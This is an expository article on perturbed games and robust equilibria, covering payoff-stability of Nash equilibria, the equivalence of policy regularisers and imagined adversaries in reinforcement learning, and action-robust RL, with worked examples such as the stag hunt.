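# Adversarially perturbed games and robust equilibria

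## What is a perturbed game, and what does it mean for its solution to hold up?

In game theory, a perturbed game is a game that an analyst deliberately alters before solving it. The alteration may make players err when they act, make their opponents deviate from their chosen strategies, or change the payoffs. The players will actually play the original, unaltered game. Often the analyst lets an adversary choose the alteration. The adversary is an added, usually imaginary player who picks whatever hurts a given player most. The analyst limits this harm with a number called the perturbation strength, which is zero in the original game.

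A game as written down is usually slightly wrong, which is one reason to solve a deliberately altered, or perturbed, version of it. In *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation-Stable Games*, Balcan and Braverman (2017) give the example of two corporations considering a new market. Their profits depend on things like the price of oil, which they can only estimate. Two other reasons are that opponents make mistakes and that some perturbed games are easier to solve than the originals. In all these cases, the analyst computes a strategy in the perturbed game and wants to know whether it holds up in the original.

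### Equilibria, values and guarantees

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and a pure strategy puts all the probability on one action. In a two-player game, let R be the table of payoffs to the player who chooses the row. If the row player picks row i with probability p_i and the column player picks column j with probability q_j, the row player's expected payoff is the sum of p_i q_j R_ij over all cells, or pRq for short.

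A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. We can check for one by testing only pure strategies, which are single actions. A mixture's payoff is a weighted average of its actions' payoffs, so if no single action improves on a player's strategy, no mixture does either. All the actions a player uses in equilibrium must also have the same expected payoff against the others' strategies, since otherwise the player would gain by moving probability from the worse ones to the better.

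In an approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount, ε, by changing only their own strategy. A stricter version, the well-supported approximate equilibrium, requires every action a player uses with positive probability to have an expected payoff within ε of the best action's. Suppose a player has two actions, with payoffs of 1 and 0.9 whatever the opponent does, and chooses between them with equal probability. The player loses 0.05 on average compared with always choosing the better action, so the strategy meets the ordinary condition at ε = 0.05 but not the stricter one, because the worse action's payoff is 0.1 below the best.

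A zero-sum game is a two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In matching pennies, the standard small example, each player shows one side of a coin. The row player gets 1 if the sides match and 0 if they differ, and the column player gets the reverse. (These payoffs add up to 1, but subtracting 1/2 from each makes the game zero-sum without affecting either player's choices.) In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability 1/2.

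A security strategy gives a player the best worst-case payoff against anything the opponents might do. In a zero-sum game, security strategies and equilibrium strategies are the same. John von Neumann proved in his 1928 minimax theorem that the most the row player can guarantee equals the lowest payoff the column player can hold them to. This number is the value of the game. In matching pennies, on the scale above, it is 1/2.

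One half of the connection is that an equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game is also a security strategy, meaning that it maximizes the payoff a player can guarantee. Let (p\*, q\*) be an equilibrium and let v be the row player's payoff. The column player cannot gain by leaving q\*, so p\* pays the row player at least v against every column strategy. No other row strategy guarantees more than v, because none pays more than v against q\*.

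The argument depends entirely on the players having opposed interests. If their interests partly coincide, an opponent who deviates from the equilibrium may hurt both players, and an equilibrium strategy then carries no guarantee.

### The stag hunt

A game that the philosopher Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, traces to a story of Rousseau's has exactly this feature. Two hunters each choose between hunting stag, which takes both of them, and hunting hare, which either can do alone. With the payoffs Skyrms uses, and the first hunter's payoff written first, the game is:

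| | Other plays Stag | Other plays Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both playing Stag is an equilibrium, since a hunter who switches to Hare drops from 4 to 3. Both playing Hare is also an equilibrium, since a hunter who switches to Stag drops from 3 to 0. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each plays Stag with probability 3/4. Skyrms points out that a player who always expects the worst hunts hare, and so does one who thinks the other equally likely to do either, because Stag is then worth 2 on average and Hare is worth 3.

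If the other hunter is supposed to play Stag but instead plays Hare with probability t, the expected payoff is 4(1 − t) from Stag and 3 from Hare. Stag is therefore the better choice only when t is below 1/4.

### Where the perturbation enters

The adversary in that calculation changes only the partner's strategy. The first hunter still chooses freely, and the payoffs stay the same. To protect themselves from this kind of disturbance, players guard against every strategy in an ambiguity set, a set of strategies centred on the one they expect the opponent to play.

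An adversary may instead interfere with a player's own actions. Suppose that with probability δ the hunter does whatever the adversary picks, regardless of what the hunter intended. Against a partner who is certain to hunt stag, the adversary's worst choice is Hare, so the hunter's expected payoff is 4 − δ from intending Stag and 3 from intending Hare. Intending Stag is therefore better for any δ below 1. The hunter's slips matter more to the partner, because each one leaves the partner hunting stag alone.

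Finally, the adversary can change the payoffs. Suppose it can move every entry of the table by up to e. To break up the stag-hunting equilibrium, it must close the gap between the 4 for a shared stag and the 3 for a hare. The smallest change that does this lowers the 4 and raises the 3 by 1/2 each, so e must be at least 1/2. If e is smaller, each player still prefers Stag when they expect the other to play it.

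A payoff perturbation can also be a regulariser, a convex function of a player's strategy that the analyst subtracts from that player's payoff as a penalty. Negative entropy is a common choice. It is lowest when the player spreads probability evenly and highest when the player commits to one action, so subtracting it favours mixing. No fixed change to the payoff table has the same effect, because the penalty depends on the whole mixture, while a table entry depends only on the actions played. An equilibrium of the penalised game is called a regularised equilibrium.

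### Three things that "holding up" can mean

When a strategy from a perturbed game is said to be robust in the original one, the claim may be any of these:

- Equilibrium: the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium of the original game, exactly or approximately.
- Guarantee: the strategy secures its player a stated payoff even when the others deviate.
- Selection: where the original game has several equilibria, the perturbation singles out one of them.

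Balcan and Braverman study whether equilibria move when the game changes. They distinguish this from work on how a player can guarantee a payoff despite uncertainty about what the others will do.

The stag hunt shows how far an equilibrium strategy and a security strategy can differ. Both hunters playing Stag is an exact equilibrium, but Stag guarantees a hunter nothing, because it yields 0 if the partner plays Hare. Hare guarantees 3. Hare is also an equilibrium strategy in this game, but a small change to the second hunter's payoffs makes it no longer one. Suppose the second hunter enjoys the chase and gets 5 from Stag whatever the first hunter does, and 3 from Hare. The second hunter then always plays Stag, and the only equilibrium is for both to do so. The first hunter's payoffs are unchanged, so Hare is still the first hunter's security strategy. Playing it gives up 1 to insure against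 the second hunter choosing Hare, which the second hunter has no reason to do.

Whether an equilibrium survives a perturbation is a separate question from whether the perturbation selects it over other equilibria. In the stag hunt, payoff changes smaller than 1/2 leave both pure equilibria in place, so they don't select between them. If a partner strays to Hare more than a quarter of the time, the equilibrium selected is the one where both hunt hare, which gives both hunters a lower payoff.

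The payoffs alone also don't determine which equilibrium wins. Skyrms reviews models in which members of a population meet, play the stag hunt, adjust their strategies and occasionally change them at random. When random changes are rare and anyone may meet anyone, the population spends almost all its time hunting hare. Arranging the players in a circle, so that each meets only neighbours, produces much the same result faster. But a group with one central figure, who interacts with everyone and revises his strategy much less often than the rest, divides its time about equally between stag and hare. All these models use stag hunt payoffs, so whether perturbation favours hare depends on who meets whom and how they revise their strategies. Game theorists also use perturbations to select equilibria more abstractly. For example, trembling-hand perfection keeps an equilibrium only if it survives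 some pattern of vanishingly small mistakes.

### Small changes in payoffs leave small gains

A general result for the equilibrium sense is that if every payoff changes by at most e, a Nash equilibrium of the perturbed game is a 2e-approximate equilibrium of the original game.

Write u(s) for a player's expected payoff in the original game when everyone's strategies are s, and u′(s) for the same player's payoff in the perturbed game. Expected payoffs are averages of table entries, so u and u′ differ by at most e whatever the strategies. Let s be a Nash equilibrium of the perturbed game, and let d be what s becomes when this one player switches to something else. Then

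u(d) ≤ u′(d) + e ≤ u′(s) + e ≤ u(s) + 2e.

The first and last steps use the bound on the payoff changes, and the middle step holds because s is an equilibrium of the perturbed game. Since the player and the switch were arbitrary, no player can gain more than 2e by switching in the original game.

The factor of two is unavoidable. In the earlier example, the player's actions are worth 1 and 0.9. If e = 0.05, a perturbation can lower the better action's payoff and raise the worse one's by 0.05, making both worth 0.95. The player may then choose the worse action in an equilibrium of the perturbed game, but in the original game that action is worth 0.1 less than the better one, which is exactly 2e.

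Balcan and Braverman prove a sharper version for two-player games. They show that the perturbed equilibrium is a well-supported 2e-equilibrium of the original, so every action a player uses has a payoff within 2e of that player's best. They also prove the converse by constructing the perturbation. Given a well-supported 2e-equilibrium, let M be the payoff of the row player's best action against the column player's strategy. Every row the player uses has a payoff between M − 2e and M, so adding a suitable constant between −e and e to all its entries brings its payoff to exactly M − e. Any unused row with a payoff above M − e can be lowered to M − e by subtracting at most e from its entries. Adjusting the column player's payoffs in the same way makes the pair of strategies an exact equilibrium of the new game. The equilibria of all games within e of the original are therefore exactly the well-supported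 2e-equilibria of the original.

The short proof requires only that the perturbation change the expected payoff of any set of strategies by at most e. So it still works when an adversary picks the change after seeing the strategies, as long as the change stays within e. It also works for regularisers, with a slightly better constant. The possible gain in the original game is at most the difference between the largest and smallest penalty. With two actions, entropy ranges from 0 to ln 2, about 0.69, so with an entropy term of weight 0.1 the possible gain is at most about 0.07. The well-supported version does not carry over in the same way, because an entropy regulariser keeps every action in use, including very bad ones at tiny probabilities.

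In a zero-sum game, if a perturbation changes each entry of the payoff matrix by at most e, then each strategy's worst-case payoff also changes by at most e. The value of the game is the best of these worst-case payoffs, so it changes by at most e too. A player who uses a security strategy of the perturbed game in the original game is therefore guaranteed at least the original value minus 2e.

### Small gains do not mean nearby strategies

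A player who wants advice may be content to know that they could gain at most 2e by switching strategies. An analyst who wants to predict play also needs the computed strategies to resemble those of an actual equilibrium. Awasthi, Balcan and colleagues study this requirement in *On Nash-Equilibria of Approximation-Stable Games*. They measure the distance between two mixed strategies as the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one into the other, so 0 means the strategies are identical and 1 means they have no action in common. The distance between two strategy pairs is the larger of the two players' distances. They call a game approximation-stable if all its ε-equilibria lie within a small distance Δ of a single true equilibrium.

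With payoffs between 0 and 1, if strategies are within α of an equilibrium, no player can gain more than 3α by deviating. But a small possible gain does not imply that the strategies are close to an equilibrium. Awasthi and colleagues first show that the distance can be at least as large as the gain whenever the equilibrium leaves some player with an unused action. If that player shifts probability α onto the unused action, the strategies move by α. With probability 1 − α the players still do what they did in equilibrium, so neither can gain more than α.

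Balcan and Braverman give a much more extreme case, a zero-sum game in which a tiny change in the payoffs makes both players switch to their opposite actions. For example, suppose the row player's payoffs are 1 and 0.99 in the top row, and 0.99 and 0.98 in the bottom row. Top is always better for the row player, and the column player, who wants the payoff to be small, goes right. The result is 0.99. Now suppose the top-left entry falls to 0.98 and the bottom-right entry rises to 1, so that no payoff changes by more than 0.02. Bottom is now always better for the row player, the column player goes left, and the result is again 0.99. Each game has only one equilibrium, and the distance between the two equilibria is 1, the maximum possible. But if both players use the new equilibrium in the old game, each could gain only 0.01 by switching actions, which is well within the bound of 0.04.

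Near-ties between actions make this game fragile, but many games have no near-ties that matter. In matching pennies, Awasthi and colleagues calculate that if the strategies are at distance Δ from the equilibrium, at least one player can gain at least Δ(1 + 2Δ)/(1 + 4Δ) by changing strategy. At a distance of 0.1, that is about 0.086. So if neither player can gain much, both are choosing heads and tails with nearly equal probability.

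In some games, the equilibrium stays the same until the perturbation reaches a threshold, then jumps. Balcan and Braverman's example is a public goods game in which two players each contribute between 0 and n − 1 dollars to a common pot and each gets back three quarters of the total. Every dollar contributed costs its giver a net 25 cents, so the only equilibrium is for both to give nothing. Balcan and Braverman divide all payoffs by n to keep the scale comparable, so for n = 10, contributing a dollar lowers the giver's payoff by 0.025. As long as every payoff changes by less than half that amount, the equilibrium stays the same. But if the row player's payoff for giving one dollar while the other gives none rises by slightly more than 0.025, the row player gives a dollar in the only equilibrium, even if no other payoff changes. By the measure of distance used here, giving one dollar is as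 far from giving nothing as giving all nine is.

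## Why does an adversary act like a penalty term?

An adversary who sees the player's mixed strategy before choosing the worst change to the payoffs has the same effect as a regulariser, whereas a fixed change cannot reproduce one. The harm the adversary causes depends on the whole strategy, as a regulariser's penalty does, and is always a convex function of it. Under mild conditions, every regulariser also has the same effect as some adversary. The proof is simplest with a single decision-maker.

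### An adversary with a fixed set of changes

Suppose the decision-maker has n actions with rewards r_1 to r_n and chooses a mixed strategy p. The expected reward is the sum of p_i r_i, or p·r for short. The adversary sees p, though not the action that chance then picks, and subtracts a vector c from the rewards. The vector must come from an uncertainty set C, which is convex, meaning that it contains every average of its members. The worst-case payoff is

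min over c in C of p·(r − c) = p·r − max over c in C of p·c.

This holds because p·r does not depend on c. The last term, called the support function of C, depends only on the strategy and C.

The support function is also convex. If p is the average of two strategies, then p·c is the average of the two strategies' values for every c. The adversary must choose a single c against p, and this cannot beat the average it would get by choosing the best c for each strategy separately. So the support function is a regulariser. In a game with several players, the same identity applies to each player if each faces their own adversary.

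Suppose first that a decision-maker chooses between two actions with rewards of 1 and 0, and that an adversary can lower each reward by up to e. The adversary lowers both by e. Because the probabilities of the two actions add up to 1, the expected reward falls by e whatever the strategy. This penalty is constant, so the decision-maker still takes the better action every time.

Suppose instead that the adversary has a total budget b to divide between the two actions. It spends the whole budget on the more likely one, so the penalty is b times the larger probability. If the decision-maker takes the better action with probability p of at least 1/2, the worst-case payoff is p(1 − b). This rises with p if b is below 1 and falls if b is above 1. With b = 1.5, mixing evenly yields −0.25 and committing to the better action yields −0.5. Mixing helps here because the adversary must divide the budget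 before the decision-maker draws an action. An adversary that saw the action first would spend the whole budget on that action, so mixing would not help.

A third option is to limit the length of c (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The adversary then points c in the direction of p, and the penalty is the maximum length times the length of p. With a maximum length of 2, the best strategy takes the better action with probability 0.689. With a maximum length of 1 or less, it takes that action every time.

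### An adversary who pays for changes

A hard limit on the adversary is not the only option. The adversary might be free to choose any c but have to pay the decision-maker a convex cost K(c). The worst-case payoff is then

min over c of [p·(r − c) + K(c)] = p·r − max over c of [p·c − K(c)].

The last term, K\*(p), is the convex conjugate of K. It is the maximum, over all changes the adversary could make, of the amount the adversary takes away minus the value of K for that change. The hard limit is the special case in which K is zero for changes inside C and infinite for changes outside it. Financial mathematicians use the same duality to write risk measures as worst cases.

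For example, let the cost be a quarter of the squared length of c. The adversary's best choice is then c = 2p, and the penalty is the squared length of p. With rewards of 1 and 0, the decision-maker does best by taking the better action with probability 0.75. The adversary then subtracts 1.5 from the better action's reward and 0.5 from the other's, which leaves both at −0.5. Adding the adversary's cost of 0.625 gives a total of 0.125.

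Taking the conjugate again leads from a regulariser back to an adversary. A convex function is the upper envelope of its tangents, so the conjugate of its conjugate is the original function (if the function has no jumps at its edges). For any such regulariser Ω, an adversary with cost Ω\* therefore produces exactly the penalty Ω. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2014) applies this to several familiar objectives. Without a regulariser, the adversary can change nothing. In Markowitz's portfolio theory, where an investor subtracts a quadratic penalty for risk from the expected return, the imagined adversary has a quadratic cost.

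*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) shows that the adversary's best change is the gradient of the regulariser, the rate at which the penalty rises with each action's probability. The decision-maker's best strategy and the adversary's best change form a Nash equilibrium, so the actions the decision-maker uses must have equal rewards after the change, as the two in the example did.

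An unused action may have a lower reward than the actions in use. If the adversary's cost is the full squared length of c, the decision-maker in the example commits to the better action. The adversary lowers its reward to 0.5 and leaves the other action's at 0, so the decision-maker still strictly prefers the better action.

### The entropy bonus

The entropy of a strategy is H(p) = −Σ p_i ln p_i, and subtracting negative entropy is the same as adding H(p) to the payoff. Suppose the adversary adds w_i to the reward of action i, and that its choices must satisfy Σ exp(−w_i) ≤ 1. The entropy is then the smallest expected addition the adversary can manage:

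H(p) = min of Σ p_i w_i over all w with Σ exp(−w_i) ≤ 1.

For the proof, write q_i for exp(−w_i). The q_i are positive and add up to at most 1. Since ln x is never larger than x − 1,

Σ p_i w_i − H(p) = −Σ p_i ln(q_i/p_i) ≥ Σ p_i (1 − q_i/p_i) ≥ 1 − Σ q_i ≥ 0,

with the sums in the first three expressions taken over the actions in use. The expected addition is therefore never below the entropy, and it equals the entropy when q_i = p_i, which means w_i = −ln p_i.

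Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, build on a forecasting result by Grünwald and Dawid that gives the formula an intuitive reading. The adversary forecasts the decision-maker's action, giving action i probability q_i. The decision-maker then collects an extra −ln q_i, which is large if the adversary thought the action unlikely, so a predictable decision-maker collects little extra.

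With rewards of 1 and 0, the strategy that maximises expected reward plus entropy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(r_i), so the probabilities are 0.731 and 0.269. The adversary adds −ln 0.731 = 0.313 to the first reward and −ln 0.269 = 1.313 to the second, so both modified rewards equal 1.313. The decision-maker's expected original reward is 0.731 and the strategy's entropy is 0.582, which also add up to 1.313.

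Both sides are playing best responses. Every strategy yields 1.313 against these additions, so the decision-maker cannot gain by switching. If it did switch, the adversary could lower the payoff by changing the additions. Against an even mix, the adversary would add 0.693 to each reward, for a payoff of 1.193. Against probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it would add 0.105 and 2.303, for a payoff of 1.225. Against a decision-maker who always takes the better action, it could bring the payoff as close to 1 as it liked by shrinking that action's addition toward zero.

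The weight on the entropy term, called the temperature τ, sets the perturbation strength and is 1 in this example. In general, the strategy gives action i a probability proportional to exp(r_i/τ), and the adversary's condition becomes Σ exp(−w_i/τ) ≤ 1.

### Why subtract log n?

The adversary in the entropy formula can only add to the rewards, because no exp(−w_i) can exceed 1 and so no w_i can be negative. Leaving all the rewards unchanged also breaks the constraint, because with n actions these terms would sum to n. The formula therefore describes a decision-maker who guards against unexpected increases in reward, and the true rewards are not among the possibilities. In a second paper, *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) acknowledge that the method is not robust with respect to the reward function it is trained on.

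Brekelmans and colleagues remove the oddity by measuring the strategy against a reference strategy. If the reference is an even mix, this amounts to subtracting ln n from the entropy bonus. The penalty becomes ln n − H(p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the even mix, which is zero when the strategy is the even mix itself. Subtracting a constant doesn't affect which strategy is best. But it shifts all the adversary's changes down by ln n. If z_i = w_i − ln n is the new change to reward i, the condition Σ exp(−w_i) ≤ 1 becomes

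(1/n) Σ exp(−z_i) ≤ 1.

Leaving the rewards unchanged now satisfies the condition exactly, so the true rewards are back in the set, though on its edge.

In the two-action example, ln 2 is 0.693. The adversary now lowers the better action's reward by 0.380 and raises the other's by 0.620, so both rewards equal 0.620. The strategy earns at least 0.620 on average for any rewards in the set, and 0.731 with the true rewards.

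Because the exponential function is convex, the condition implies that the changes z_i average at least zero across the actions. The adversary can therefore lower some rewards only if it raises others by at least as much in total. It can never lower a single reward by more than τ ln n, where n is the number of actions and τ is the temperature. With two actions and a temperature of 0.1, that limit is about 0.07. The limit shrinks to zero as the temperature approaches zero. At very high temperatures, the only remaining requirement is that the changes average at least zero.

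Raising the temperature enlarges the set if the reference strategy is included but shrinks it otherwise, because larger additions are then needed to meet the condition. Brekelmans and colleagues identify this shrinkage as the source of a puzzling suggestion by Eysenbach and Levine that stronger regularisation might make a strategy less robust.

Ortega and Lee derive the same strategy by penalizing the adversary's changes instead of limiting them. Their adversary may make any change, but the penalty rises exponentially as it lowers rewards. If the constant is chosen so that making no change incurs no penalty, the penalty is the average of exp(−z_i) minus 1. It is exactly zero at the adversary's best choice, which is why the penalty and the limit lead to the same payoff.

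### Decisions in many steps

A Markov decision process models one agent acting in steps, where each action yields a reward and a random next state. A policy gives a mixed strategy for every state. The agent usually discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t, where γ is between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning is the study of how to learn good policies. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds the policy's entropy in each visited state to the reward.

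Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, prove the support-function identity for this setting. The proof assumes that the agent knows the transition probabilities and that the adversary has a separate uncertainty set for the rewards in each state. The worst-case value of a policy in a state is then the expected reward, minus the support function for that state, plus the discounted value of the next state. So the agent can solve an ordinary penalised problem instead of searching for the worst rewards at every step. Requiring separate sets is restrictive, but without that requirement worst-case problems of this kind can be NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known.

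We can also reach this conclusion by treating the whole process as a single decision about how often to visit each state-action pair, with later visits given less weight. The expected total reward is linear in these frequencies, just as p·r is linear in p. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, use this for any concave objective. They show that its best value equals the lowest total an adversary can reach by choosing a new reward function. This total is the most reward the agent can get under that function, plus the adversary's penalty for choosing it. The result also covers objectives with no given reward, such as imitating an expert's behaviour.

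Husain and colleagues also prove that the regularised policy is an ordinary optimal policy for the worst-case rewards, but other policies can be optimal for them too. In the two-action example the worst-case rewards are equal, so every strategy is optimal. They also show that over many steps, in the entropy case and others that meet a technical condition, the worst-case reward can be written as V(s) − γE[V(s′)], where V assigns a number to each state, s is the current state and s′ is the next. When the agent adds up these rewards with discounting, each −γV(s′) cancels the V(s) term of the following step. The expected total is therefore the V of the starting state under every policy, so every policy is optimal. The regularised policy differs from the others in that these rewards are the worst ones for it.

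Brekelmans and colleagues show that in each state the adversary subtracts τ ln(π/π₀) from an action's reward, where π is the policy's probability for the action and π₀ is the reference policy's. This lowers the reward for actions the agent takes more often than the reference policy does, and raises it for actions the agent takes less often. If the policy is optimal, the amount subtracted equals the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. The agent is then indifferent between all actions in every state. In their small grid-world example, an agent earns 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping into water. In the square just left of the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving right and raises the rewards for moving up or down, towards the water.

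In the second paper by Eysenbach and Levine, the adversary has more freedom. A constant ε limits only an average over the states the policy visits, so the adversary can make large changes in a few states and small ones elsewhere. In a one-step problem, the logarithm of Σ exp(−w_i) must be at most ε. Raising ε enlarges the adversary's set of perturbations and lowers every strategy's worst-case payoff by the amount of the increase, so the same strategy is best for every ε. The entropy formula above is the case ε = 0, and the version with ln n subtracted is the case ε = ln n.

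### When the adversary changes what happens next

A penalty on the policy alone is enough when the adversary can change only the rewards. If the adversary can also change the transition probabilities, the harm depends on how much better some next states are than others. Moving probability between equally good states, for example, does no harm. Derman and colleagues show that the penalty must therefore depend on state values as well as on the policy.

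Eysenbach and Levine nevertheless use entropy alone to derive a lower bound on what a policy earns under the original reward when an adversary changes the dynamics, but the policy is trained on a different reward. Suppose all rewards are positive and an episode lasts T steps. Instead of the reward r, the agent maximises (ln r)/T plus the entropy of the next state, with the usual entropy bonus for its actions. Eysenbach and Levine call this reward pessimistic because the logarithm penalises low rewards heavily.

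The proof turns changed dynamics into changed rewards. The expected total under the new dynamics equals an expectation under the old ones in which each episode is weighted by the product, over its steps, of the new transition probability divided by the old one. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with one term per step. Each term can be treated as a change to that step's reward, and the entropy formula then gives the worst case. The proof twice replaces the logarithm of an average with the average of the logarithms, which is never larger, so the result is only a bound, and it can be loose.

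The published inequality also leaves out a constant ε, which here is the limit on the adversary's changes to the dynamics. The proof replaces this limit with a penalty but does not subtract ε afterwards. For example, suppose there is one step, two equally likely actions that both earn 1, and a next state that is certain. The stated bound is 2, but the reward plus the entropy is only 1 + 0.693. In the corrected inequality, the logarithm of the expected total reward is at least the pessimistic objective plus ln T minus ε. The ranking of policies stays the same as long as ε is the same for all of them, but the guaranteed reward is smaller than the published one.

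The pessimistic reward is also hard to compute in practice, because the agent has to know how random the next state is after each action. The term for this randomness drops out only if the randomness is the same everywhere. The theorem doesn't guarantee how well an agent trained on the ordinary reward plus entropy will do on that reward when the dynamics change.

### Which changes does a penalty cover?

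Each regulariser protects against a specific set of changes, which may not be the ones a user is worried about. The table gives the worst-case payoffs of three strategies in the example with rewards of 1 and 0. The entropy strategy uses temperature 1, and the last row uses the set with ln 2 subtracted.

| What the adversary may do | Always take the better action | Entropy strategy (0.731, 0.269) | Mix evenly |
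|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | **1** | 0.731 | 0.5 |
| Lower each reward by up to 0.5 | **0.5** | 0.231 | 0 |
| Divide a total cut of 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.366 | **−0.25** |
| Make any change in the entropy set | 0.307 | **0.620** | 0.5 |

The entropy strategy is best only against the adversary that matches it. If each reward estimate may be off by up to 0.5, adding entropy lowers the worst-case reward by 0.269, the same amount as when the estimates are correct. Suppose only the better action's reward falls, from 1 to 0.5. The entropy strategy then earns 0.366, while always taking that action earns 0.5. If the reward falls to −0.5 instead, the entropy strategy loses 0.366, while always taking that action loses 0.5. Mixing does better in this second case only because the reward falls far enough to make the other action better.

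Eysenbach and Levine raise the same concern about dynamics, noting that maximum-entropy methods may not be robust to the sets more commonly used in earlier work on robust control.

More than one set of rewards can give the same penalty for a given policy. Derman and colleagues start from a set and derive the regulariser. For the Kullback–Leibler penalty, their set changes with the policy, and in the two-action example it contains every pair of rewards that are both at least 0.620. The penalty for that policy is the same as before, but Brekelmans and colleagues point out that their own set is larger. The difference matters here because the smaller set leaves out the true rewards of 1 and 0.

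A user who knows which errors to expect can avoid the mismatch by starting from the set of those errors and using its support function as the penalty, as Derman and colleagues do. For independent errors of a fixed size in each reward, the support function is a constant, so no regularisation is needed.

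## What changes when an adversary can replace or shift a player's own actions?

A player's strategy should depend on whether the adversary replaces actions or shifts them. If the adversary occasionally acts in the player's place, the player should avoid situations where one wrong action would do great harm, and never needs to randomise. If the adversary shifts every action slightly, the player may need to keep a safety margin, and sometimes does better by randomising.

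*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) defines both kinds of interference for a Markov decision process. In each step, the agent chooses an action x and the adversary chooses an action y. The perturbation strength in both models is α. In the replacement model, x takes effect with probability 1 − α and y with probability α. In the shift model, actions are numbers or lists of numbers, such as the forces of a robot's motors, and the action that takes effect is always (1 − α)x + αy. The set of actions must be convex so that this average is also a possible action. Tessler and colleagues compare replacement to a sudden push on a robot, and shifting to a constant force, such as the extra weight of a robot that is heavier than expected.

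Both models are zero-sum games, in which the agent collects the reward and the adversary pays it. Write r(s, x) for the reward for action x in state s, and P(s′ | s, x) for the probability that the next state is s′. The replacement game has

reward (1 − α) r(s, x) + α r(s, y) and next-state probabilities (1 − α) P(s′ | s, x) + α P(s′ | s, y),

while the shift game has

reward r(s, (1 − α)x + αy) and next-state probabilities P(s′ | s, (1 − α)x + αy).

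In the replacement game, each player's action has a separate term. In the shift game, the two actions enter the same function, so the effect of one can depend on the other.

### Occasional takeovers

Suppose the agent acts only once. If it chooses x and the adversary chooses y, its expected reward under replacement is (1 − α)r(x) + αr(y). The adversary's term doesn't depend on the agent's choice, so for any α below 1 the agent should pick the action with the highest original reward. Takeovers lower the payoff and multiply the gap between any two of the agent's actions by 1 − α, but they never reverse the order. In the stag hunt, for example, the advantage of intending Stag over intending Hare shrank from 1 to 1 − δ. An entropy penalty, by contrast, makes an agent mix even in a single decision.

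Over several steps, the agent's choices also determine where it will be when the adversary next takes over. Suppose the agent first chooses between a short route and a safe one, and then takes one more action on the route it is on. On the short route, the right action earns 10 and the wrong one loses 100. On the safe route, the right action earns 8 and the wrong one 7. There is no discounting. With takeovers, the routes are worth

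short: 10(1 − α) − 100α = 10 − 110α

safe: 8(1 − α) + 7α = 8 − α.

The safe route is better once α exceeds 2/109, or about 0.018. At α = 0.05, it is worth 7.95 and the short route only 4.5. The adversary may also take over the choice of route, but this doesn't affect which route the agent should intend, for the same reason as in the single decision. An agent that finds itself on the short route should still take the right action there, so only the choice that leads to the risky state changes.

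If no takeover ever happens, the agent on the safe route earns 8 instead of 10. The safe route would also be too cautious against ordinary mistakes. If a slip made both actions equally likely, instead of always producing the worse one, the short route would remain better until α reached about 0.037.

### Why the agent never needs to randomise

Let V(s) be the value of the replacement game starting from state s, and let Q(s, x) be the reward for action x plus the discounted value of the states it leads to, with the adversary active in all later steps. Then

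V(s) = (1 − α) max over x of Q(s, x) + α min over y of Q(s, y).

To see why, fix the values of the next states. The payoff is then the sum of a term that depends only on x and a term that depends only on y. The agent should maximise its term and the adversary should minimise its own, whatever the other does, so it makes no difference who moves first. No mixture of actions can do better than the best action in it, so the best deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in a given state, is as good as any random one.

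Tessler and colleagues prove this for discounted problems without a final step. If two different guesses for V are put into the right-hand side, the gap between the results is at most γ, the discount factor, times the gap between the guesses, so repeated substitution leads to a single solution. For processes with a fixed number of steps, *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a proof that works backwards from the last step.

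A policy's worst-case payoff in the replacement game is also a lower bound on its payoff in the original problem. The adversary could copy the agent's policy, and takeovers would then change nothing, so the agent would get its original payoff. The adversary's most damaging policy therefore gives the agent at most that payoff.

If no reward is negative and the process lasts H steps, the robust policy still earns at least (1 − α)^H of the best payoff in the original problem. With 10 steps and α = 0.01, this is about 90%. The bound holds because the adversary never takes over with probability (1 − α)^H, so the policy that is best in the original problem keeps at least that fraction of its payoff in the replacement game. The robust policy does at least as well in the replacement game, and it earns at least as much in the original problem as it does there.

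The same deterministic policy is also best against an adversary with more freedom, which can move up to α of the probability in the agent's strategy from any actions to any others. Liu and colleagues note that replacement never changes a strategy by more than this. The two adversaries can do exactly the same things to a deterministic strategy, but the freer one can do more harm to a mixed strategy because it can take probability from the good actions alone. For instance, if the agent mixes evenly between two actions and α is 1/2, the freer adversary can make the worse action certain, while replacement leaves the better one with a probability of at least 1/4.

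### Computing the policy

Tessler and colleagues solve the replacement game by policy iteration, updating the two players in turn. The agent first finds its best response to the adversary's current policy by solving an ordinary Markov decision problem. Then, in every state, the adversary switches to the action that minimizes the sum of the reward and the discounted value of the next state, using the values from the agent's best response.

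In the route example with α = 0.05, suppose the adversary begins with a harmless policy of taking the short route and then the right action. The agent also takes the short route, for a payoff of 10. The adversary then switches to the wrong action on both routes. At the start it chooses the safe route, because that route was worth only 8 in the previous round. The agent responds with the safe route and gets 7.95. The short route is now worth 4.5, so the adversary switches back to it at the start, and the payoff falls to 0.95 × 7.95 + 0.05 × 4.5, or about 7.78. After that, neither player can improve.

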